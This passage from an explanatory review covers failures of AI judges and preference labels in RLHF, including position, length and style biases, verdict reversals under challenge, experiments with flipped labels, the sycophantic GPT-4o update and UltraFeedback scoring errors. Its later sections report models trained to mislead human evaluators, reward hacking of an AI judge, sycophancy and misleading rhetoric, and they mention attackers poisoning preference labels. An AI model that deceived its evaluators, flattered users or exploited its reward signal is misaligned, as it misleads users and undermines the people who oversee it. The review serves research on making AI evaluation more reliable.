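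Correcting for a judge's errors can also make the worse of two AI models look better if both get the same correction, as Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of model X's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If X is right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 62% of its answers, and correcting for those error rates recovers the true 60%. Model Y is right only 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive. The judge accepts 50% of them and 90% of Y's right answers, or 70% overall. Applying X's correction to Y gives 71%, which puts Y ahead.

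### Harsher on some subjects than others

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine models the same ten-question hate speech survey about social media comments that more than 11,000 people had already answered. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person. The difference is mostly a level shift, since scores estimated from the models alone put the comments in nearly the same order as scores estimated from people (rank correlation 0.92).

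Reversing the order of the survey questions also made most models less likely to flag comments, and GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the next higher rating fell by 46%. If a developer uses the same question order for every response, this shift in level cancels out when responses are compared.

The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant departure from the model's usual severity. All nine models flagged comments targeting Muslims more readily, and they generally flagged comments targeting gay people less readily. Such differential severity can reverse a preference when only one of two responses mentions the group. With almost 6,000 comments, even small departures can be statistically significant, so the count doesn't show how many preferences would reverse.

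Adjusting for judges' severity doesn't guarantee that the resulting ranking is right. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 small AI models and eight people. The two panels' quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37. Keeping just the seven largest models raised it to 0.41, and also limiting the human panel to its three experts raised it to 0.69. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the five crowd workers on the human panel.

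The AI judges were least predictable when rating whether a summary agreed with its source. On this criterion, 75% of the summaries had prediction errors above the AI panel's overall median, compared with 51% for the human panel. If the errors are random, they would weaken a trained AI's preference for factual accuracy.

### Comparisons can magnify style

Asking a judge to compare two responses removes the effect of its severity, but it may also make the judge more sensitive to style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested this with four open-weight models. Each judge assessed pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more polite and agreeable, with instructions not to change any facts. The judge assessed the pair again, and a preference for the rewritten answer counted as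 a flip.

The audit had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and also score each answer on its own from 1 to 7. It also measured how often the judge called a tie between answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, comparisons | Ties, scores | Ties, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
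| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, style flipped about 35% of the comparisons and 9% of the preferences based on scores, and the larger judges did no better than the small ones. Severity can't explain the difference between the two formats, because the same judge assessed both answers in each. In the earlier formula for feature bias, comparing two answers seems to raise $w$, the weight that a judge gives to an irrelevant feature.

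A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, so a low flip rate alone isn't enough to recommend scoring. A further test shows that the scores were still informative. The researchers paired answers that followed three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or all three. Without added style, both scoring and comparison usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate.

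When the researchers made the style of the three lowest-ranked AI systems' answers more assertive, those systems climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

The judges were open-weight models from 2024, so current judges may behave differently. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) also cites earlier research that found comparisons more reliable than scores in many settings. The experiments with people found no consistent advantage for either format. Still, the results support having one judge score each response separately and then subtracting one score from the other.

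### Position and length

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges, including leading models from early 2026, for position bias by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. A judge without this bias would favor each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away.

Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while the rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. A judge can change many verdicts without favoring either position overall if it favors the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning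 where models had it, so judges that reason first may do better.

When pairs are shown in random order, position bias weakens a preference instead of reversing it. Asking the same question repeatedly in the same order doesn't help. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest position bias, also had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.99.

Taking a majority vote among a judge's repeated verdicts adds little accuracy. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46% of the time on LLMBar with one vote and 48% with five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes.

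Randomizing the order of answers doesn't cancel length bias, and the evidence on how large that bias is remains mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). This doesn't prove the judges ignored length. If longer answers were usually better, an unbiased judge would tend to favor them, so a correlation near zero could mean the judges were biased against longer answers.

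Yang and colleagues instead added the same harmless padding to answers, making them longer but no better. Their measure of length bias was 55% for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 13% for the MiniMax judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction designed for one company's judges may not work for another's. The paper reports style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 and warns that this bias could disadvantage AI systems that use less formatting.

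### Cyclic preferences

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* also tested for circular preferences, in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. These appeared in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

Even a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce a cycle among the three kettle responses 12.7% of the time through random error. If the errors vary from one occasion to the next, the cycles disappear from the averages as labels accumulate. But if an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same comparison, collecting more labels from it won't remove its cycles.

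No set of scores can reproduce a persistent cycle in a judge's preferences. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. Scores that match the first two results must rank A above B and B above C. They therefore rank A above C, which contradicts the third result.

If the developer samples all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score, so the judge's three clear preferences disappear. If the developer instead samples C against A a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores are 1.48 for A, 0.74 for B and 0 for C, although the judge still prefers C to A. Sampling A against B less often instead would put B on top. When preferences form a cycle, the highest-scoring option can therefore depend on how often the developer samples each pair.

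*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures something different. The judge compared every pair of responses to each question, and the researchers counted every response that belonged to a cyclic group. A single inconsistent verdict can put many responses in such a group. If a judge ranks five responses correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best, nine of its ten verdicts are right, yet all five responses count as cyclic.

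Yu and colleagues also trained new judges after removing the verdicts that caused cycles, about 20% of the total, from the training data. With these judges, 50% of responses were in cyclic groups, compared with 64% for judges trained on all the data. The new judges were more consistent, but their agreement with people was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

Cycles seem to make rankings of AI systems less accurate. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026), two judges compared 20 language models on MT-Bench questions and reworded versions of them. Sets of comparisons with more cycles produced rankings further from those of a public leaderboard. With GPT-5 as the judge, dropping the most cyclic sets reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056, where 0 is an identical ranking and 1 is a reversed one.

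The damage was limited, however. Even without this filtering, Bradley–Terry scores predicted GPT-5's verdicts on new comparisons about as well as each pair's raw win rate did. These rankings combine many questions, so cycles on individual questions can average out. A reward model scores single responses, so it may benefit less from this averaging.

### Verdicts that change under challenge

A judge that reliably repeats its verdict may still change it when challenged. Dutta and Moharir had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judge 100 pairs of answers, then followed up in several ways.

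| Follow-up | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Same question again | 1% |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| Challenge in favor of the rejected answer | 49% |
| The same, citing experts who disagree | 74% |
| Challenge in favor of an answer chosen regardless of the first verdict | 19% |

In the test with the 49% rate, the challenge always favored the rejected answer, so every change of verdict moved toward the favored answer, whether the challenge had persuaded the judge or only unsettled it. The last test in the table separates these two effects. Persuasion would have led the judges to choose the favored answer more often, but they chose it 49% of the time after a challenge and 51% after a neutral request. The challenges therefore unsettled verdicts without steering them in a consistent direction. This makes the 49% rate in the earlier test hard to explain, because a challenge that only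 unsettles a judge should have a similar effect whichever answer it favors.

In the test where challenges citing experts always favored the rejected answer, agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%, and a Bradley–Terry ranking built from the verdicts changed in six of eight places. In the other test, agreement fell only from 64% to 60%, and the combined verdicts left the order of all six AI systems the same.

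Reversals were more common on difficult pairs. When challenges favored the rejected answer, verdicts changed in 75% of cases where the two judges had initially disagreed and in 43% of the others. Challenges would therefore most weaken preferences that were already weak. If verdicts instead reversed at random, a 19% rate would shrink a preference's margin by 39%, and a 49% rate would almost erase it.

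Developers who collect preference labels usually ask for each verdict only once, so the judge isn't challenged. But a response could itself appeal to experts. If judges gave way to such appeals, they would have a feature bias that training could teach the policy to exploit. Dutta and Moharir didn't test appeals inside responses.

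## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers study what a model learns from faulty judgments by corrupting a known share of the labels in an existing preference dataset, training a model on the result and testing it on labels they left unchanged. The theory for one rater predicts that random flips at rates below 50% will narrow the gaps between scores but keep the responses in the same order, while errors linked to a feature such as length can reverse the order at much lower rates.

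### Noise in the strength of a preference

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters compare pairs of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (the second is much better) to 3 (the first is much better). In some runs they moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, which they call a systematic shift. In others they replaced labels with a random draw from the seven levels. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public test on which guessing scores about 0.50.

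| Labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The experiment doesn't test whether level shifts are harmless, so the middle column isn't evidence that they are. Moving a label one step can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't turn a win into a loss. Steps up and steps down also mostly average out. A harsh rater wouldn't change the grades, because severity cancels when one person compares two responses. Moving every label one level up would imitate a rater who favors whichever response comes first, not a harsh rater.

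Random replacement reverses far fewer preferences than the number of labels replaced, because a random draw picks the wrong winner only three times in seven. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the clear preferences. Even when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 75%, correct labels outnumbered reversed ones by 57% to 32%. With unlimited data the model should have kept the right order, but its accuracy fell by 12 points. Differences of a few points mean little, however. Accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 0.80 to 0.88 when the researchers moved every label by one level, which is hard to explain except by chance.

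### Reversing a known share of labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs. Wu then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

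The margin fell much sooner than accuracy. Wu estimates that flipping 16.3% of labels halved the small model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. The small model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it dropped by 17.4 points, to chance.

This is broadly what the flip formula predicts, but the larger model's figure doesn't fit. According to the formula, a gap of three logits halves at a flip rate of 15% and a gap of one logit at 23.5%. No gap needs a flip rate above 25% to halve. The small model's 16.3% matches a typical gap of about 2.7 logits, but the larger model's 32.6% is too high for a gap of any size. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption. The 32.6% estimate also comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%, so it could be quite inaccurate.

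The formula assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the same flip rate can lower accuracy by very different amounts. When about a fifth of the labels were flipped, the accuracy of Wu's small model fell by 2.5 points after one pass through 160,800 pairs. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, which made five passes through 8,677 pairs, and by 15.9 points in Nishimori and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment, which made a hundred passes through 10,000 pairs. The three tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy fell more in the experiments with more passes, which fits the idea that models memorize wrong labels when they see them repeatedly.

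Wu also found that the small model relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% flips. With limited data, a simple feature such as length may be easier to pick out from the noise than accuracy or relevance, even though random flips in theory weaken the evidence for every feature equally.

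Wu goes further and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length. The evidence is a rank correlation of 0.39 with 50% of labels flipped, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.15. A model also can't learn anything about length from labels that are flipped half the time, so any such ordering must come from its earlier training or from chance.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

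Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on how much higher it scores.

Verdicts that change from right to wrong and verdicts that change from wrong to right also offset each other in the accuracy figure. Wu reports how often the small model's verdict differed from that of a model trained on the original labels. Combined with the drop in accuracy, this shows how many verdicts changed in each direction.

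| Labels flipped | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 13% | 17.4 points |

When 10% of the training labels were flipped, about one verdict in nine changed, but accuracy hardly moved because nearly as many verdicts became correct as became incorrect. Many of the newly correct verdicts are probably not real improvements, since the test labels also contain errors, and when two responses are similar, a changed verdict is almost as likely to match the label as to contradict it. Some verdicts would also change between any two training runs.

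*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) separates accuracy from the size of the gaps more directly. Its method uses a second set of labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. The researchers flipped only these second labels, so every preference label still named the right winner. When they flipped half, the trained models' win rates fell in both versions of the method, while accuracy fell slightly in one and rose slightly in the other.

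The reward margin is therefore a better warning sign than accuracy, but reward scores have no fixed scale, so a developer can only tell whether a margin of 0.5 is low by comparing it with the margin of a model trained on clean labels. With such a model for reference, a standard statistical test of the individual verdicts detected the corruption every time when 20% of labels were flipped, and in 64% of comparisons when 10% were flipped. A developer whose only dataset is corrupted has no clean model to compare with.

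### From flipped labels to worse outputs

Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote up to 64 responses, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. Selection by a reward model trained on clean labels improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%.

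Each corrupted model's own score for its picks kept rising with N, which Wu calls an illusion of optimization. The score would rise even if it were random, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 4. A developer therefore can't use the reward model's own scores to check whether selection is working.

Training a policy on flipped labels also makes its outputs worse. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 20,000 pairs. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, the model's win rate against reference answers fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, a model trained with a symmetric loss, which is designed to tolerate flips, won 82.1% on Anthropic's dataset and 60.7% on UltraFeedback.

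*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) found larger losses. In four comparisons, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the starting model by 16 to 19 points. The lowest win rate was still 54.5%, so even the most heavily corrupted training improved on the starting model. This agrees with Nishimori and colleagues' proof that scores in the right order are enough for some improvement.

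The damage looks larger in a direct comparison with a model trained on clean labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates from such a comparison, where 50% would mean equal quality. Models trained with DPO on flipped labels won 45.9% of the time at a flip rate of 10% and 34.5% at 30%, although their accuracy on clean preferences fell only slightly. The paper's method, which gives less weight to suspect pairs, won between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. Undoing the flips can't fully explain how it beat DPO trained on clean labels, so it may also have discounted errors already in the dataset.

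### Which labels are wrong

All these experiments flipped labels at random. To test whether it matters which labels are wrong, Wu also reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (the close pairs) in one version of the dataset and the 30% with the largest margins (the clear pairs) in another. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin of both models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. In the small model, reversing the close pairs changed 40% of verdicts and reversing the clear pairs changed 23%, compared with 20% for random flips at the same rate. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns.

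The flip formula predicts the opposite, that wrong labels do more harm on clear pairs than on close ones. If A leads B by 0.2 logits, reversing the labels lowers A's share of wins from 55% to 45%, which removes little information. If A leads by 3 logits, its share drops from 95% to 5%. Wrong labels on clear pairs also have the largest effect on the standard training loss.

The results in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) were closer to this prediction. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell faster on a dataset with large differences between chosen and rejected responses than on one with smaller differences. The margins Wu used to sort the pairs may be a poor guide to how clear a preference is. Until someone replicates the contrast, it is a weak basis for deciding which labels to check.

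The evidence on errors linked to a feature is more consistent with the theory. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset either at random or by length, the latter to make shorter responses seem better. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several methods, including Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO that tolerates random errors by giving less weight to labels that fit badly. The table shows how often the trained models ranked test pairs correctly.

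| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With DPO, flipping 10% of the labels based on response length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. A small share can have this effect because all the errors favor the same kind of response. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of pairs. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowers that to 54%. If all the flips fall on pairs that the longer response won, it wins only 45%, so the data favor shorter responses even though 90% of the labels are correct.

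Dr. DPO did better than DPO under random flips but ranked most test pairs in the wrong order when the flips depended on response length. This is probably because, once the model has learned to prefer short responses, the method treats correct labels that favor long ones as errors and gives them less weight. A method that corrects random errors can therefore strengthen a bias. This can also happen with deliberate poisoning, since an attacker would flip labels in a chosen pattern rather than at random.

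### Whether raters notice a reversed label

Wu also tested whether raters would notice a reversal. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four cases per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain their choice. They objected in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In 42 of the unnoticed cases, people gave reasons that fitted the rejected response. In another 69, their reasons fitted the response they had chosen, and the remaining 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response.

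The 91% does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because people made their original choices normally and the swap came afterward. The page also showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two. The result suggests that asking raters to explain their choices would be a weak safeguard against software that records labels backwards.

AI judges more often noticed when their choice was misreported, but they usually gave in when told the other response was better. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models had given a verdict without reasons, four accepted it significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the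 model to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results gave in at a median rate of 91%. A developer who double-checks an AI judge's labels should therefore avoid hinting at the expected answer.

### Biases from ordinary labels

Reward models also pick up biases from labels that nobody corrupted on purpose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of responses that differed mainly in one surface feature, such as added length. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The researchers describe this as overreliance, but it is also a reversal, because the models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

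A bias can survive even when developers tell the judge to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge compared responses using Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A reward model fitted to these verdicts still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then required undesirable behaviors to have zero or negative weights, which made the model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. This constraint only works for biases that the developer has listed.

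*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that training makes a policy more sycophantic when raters compare a response that agrees with the user to one that doesn't, and favor agreement more than quality justifies. Including users on both sides of a debate doesn't solve the problem, because the raters favor agreement whichever side the user takes. The paper predicts that this bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

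### Models that become more convincing when wrong

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, training may reward answers that only seem correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. With a reward model trained for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%. In programming, that share rose by 18 percentage points.

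Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of this to bugs. In the reading task, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage. The model being trained usually saw too little of the passage to find the right answer, so it could earn a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively. When they fixed these problems in one experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy to over 70%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

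The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it shows what can happen when an evaluator lacks the information to check an answer and rewards it anyway.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence with an AI judge. The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge never saw the reference answers, which they used only to measure accuracy. During training, the judge's approval kept rising, but its verdicts became less reliable and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. Averaging eight verdicts for each reward didn't prevent this.

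In a second version, a copy of the model acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the reference answers. The critic could also exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, which won almost every time in early runs without a word limit, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

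Outside mathematics, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The missing experiment

Few studies, if any, add both a pure level shift and a reversal of matching size to the same training pipeline. One reason is that a level shift changes no labels when the same rater judges both responses. In *ABC-Align* (2026), for example, a simulated judge scores responses on 20 features, and the researchers set how far its weights depart from the true ones. A larger departure produces more wrong labels, but adding a constant to all the judge's scores would change no labels.

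None of the experiments described here gives different faults to different raters. A useful experiment would have several raters score responses separately. In one run, some raters would subtract one logit from the score of every response, and in a matching run, they would subtract it only from the scores of long responses. The experiment could also compare assigning raters to responses at random with assigning them by response length.

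Fu and colleagues ran the closest test of a level shift by squashing reward scores into a limited range before training. The squashing curves are steep near zero and almost flat at high scores, so a shift changes the gaps between scores. On one such curve, scores of 1 and 2 end up 0.20 apart, but raising both by 3 points shrinks the gap to 0.0006. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes the shift, and versions with this step consistently had higher win rates than versions without it. However, the subtraction also removes differences between prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one rater's harshness.

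## Cases from deployed systems and public datasets

Researchers running an experiment can corrupt one thing and leave the rest alone, but companies usually change several things at once. A case from a deployed system can therefore show that a failure happened and still leave its cause uncertain, though the class of corruption is often easier to establish than the cause.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

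On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began returning users to an earlier version.

OpenAI trains its models on several separately weighted reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses.

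A weighted sum shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal puts kettle response A two points ahead of the flattering C, while the thumbs signal puts C three points ahead of A. If the thumbs signal has a share $v$ of the total weight, A's lead is

$$2(1-v)-3v=2-5v$$

A leads by 1 when the share is 20% and trails by 0.5 when the share is 50%. The order reverses above 40%, even though neither signal changes.

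To make the model more flattering, the thumbs signal had to score flattering responses higher than others. This is a feature bias, which reverses a preference when the bonus for the feature exceeds the real difference in quality. General leniency would not have this effect, because it cancels when training compares two responses. If users gave every response a thumbs-up, the thumbs signal couldn't distinguish between them, and the primary signal would determine the preference.

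Leniency could still have contributed indirectly, because each thumbs rating applies to a single response. If generous users also tended to receive more agreeable responses, their high ratings could have trained the model to agree more, even if the agreement did not cause those ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy for two reasons. Its offline evaluations covered personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding, but none of the tests it required for deployment tracked sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users probably liked agreement as much as the users whose ratings had trained the model, so a larger trial would not have revealed the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it,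 and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The class of corruption is fairly certain, but it is less clear that the thumbs signal caused the change in the model's behavior. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no comparison of training with and without the thumbs signal.

### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

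*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a mechanism that would fit the GPT-4o case. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its responses. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$ over the responses that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. Training with a KL penalty changes the share that agrees to

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

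Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, an agreement rate of 20% rises to 33%, but a rate of 1% rises only to 2%. Training adds little agreement with a particular falsehood if the model almost never agreed with it before.

The exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, so training can make agreement more common even if agreeing responses score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 4, for an average of 0.4. Training with a strong penalty ($\tau=4$) lowers the share of responses that agree from 20% to 19%, but a weaker penalty ($\tau=1$) raises it from 20% to 37%.

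The gap in scores depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even if a majority prefers agreement on most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative. This result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

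Researchers tested how often public reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

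This supports the predicted mechanism, but the responses that endorsed the mistake came from a model instructed to endorse it, and the reward models weren't OpenAI's. The paper also proposes penalizing agreeing responses just enough to stop agreement from growing. In the example with $\tau=1$, the penalty would be 0.85 points. The researchers haven't tested this in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express only through tone or framing.

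### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

The diagnosis is more certain for UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four AI responses to each. GPT-4 rated every response on four criteria and also wrote a critique with an overall score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how developers turned the scores into pairs for training a chatbot called Zephyr, using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and drawing the rejected one at random from the other three.

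In November 2023, dvsrepo (2023), a developer at the data company Argilla, reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that some responses that deserved the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones, often 10. If four responses deserve 1, 6, 7 and 8, and the 1 becomes a 10, the worst response becomes the chosen one. The preference is then reversed whichever of the other three is drawn for comparison, because all of them are better.

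GPT-4's critiques of these responses were harsh, so the error was in the recorded scores, not in its judgment. Argilla's team found the error by sorting the chosen responses by score and reading those at the top. They could detect it because the dataset included written feedback alongside the scores, a combination that *UltraFeedback* (2023) had presented as unique among open datasets.

To find faulty examples, Argilla's developers ran the critiques through a program that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a negative critique, and the developers thought most of them needed correcting. This count is approximate because the program made mistakes. It classified one critique as 99% positive even though its complaint was that the response contained no output. The documentation for Notus, a chatbot that Argilla trained, gives the number of affected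 prompts as about 2,000, or 3%.

The other figure from the same documentation, about 50%, is the share of prompts whose chosen response changed when Argilla ranked the responses differently for Notus. Instead of using the overall scores, Argilla ranked responses by their average rating on the separate criteria. The known faulty examples can explain only about 3 of those 50 percentage points. The rest comes from measuring quality differently, and many of the changes may be between responses of similar quality.

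Notus, trained with Zephyr's recipe but on new labels, beat Zephyr on a standard benchmark. This suggests the new labels were better overall, but it doesn't show how much harm the error did, because Argilla replaced the valid overall scores along with the faulty ones.

The faulty labels all favored very bad responses, so a reward model could learn to reward whatever those responses had in common. If the same 3% of labels had been wrong at random, the margins between responses would have shrunk by only 6%. The errors were also concentrated at the top of the scale. About 10,000 prompts had a best score of around 9 or more, and the 1,800 suspect responses account for 18% of those best scores. A developer who kept only the highest scores to improve the data could have raised the error rate sixfold.

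### Four criteria in one label

Even with corrected scores, someone has to decide how to combine them into a preference label. UltraFeedback rates responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but each pair has only one winner. Choosing the winner by average score is a form of pooling, across criteria instead of people. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. A response that complies gets 5, 4, 4 and 5 on the four criteria, and a refusal gets 1, 5, 5 and 2. The averages are 4.5 and 3.25, so training favors the dangerous answer even if every rating is accurate.

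*Helpful or Safe?* looks for this effect in 500 random pairs from the dataset. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge only safety agreed on 45.2%, slightly below chance (p = 0.033). The researchers conclude that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A rate of 45% means the labels are nearly unrelated to the safety scores. Many random pairs may also involve no danger, and on those the safety scorer could be responding to irrelevant differences. A sample of dangerous requests would test more directly how real conflicts were labeled.

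### Harsher voters, same ranking

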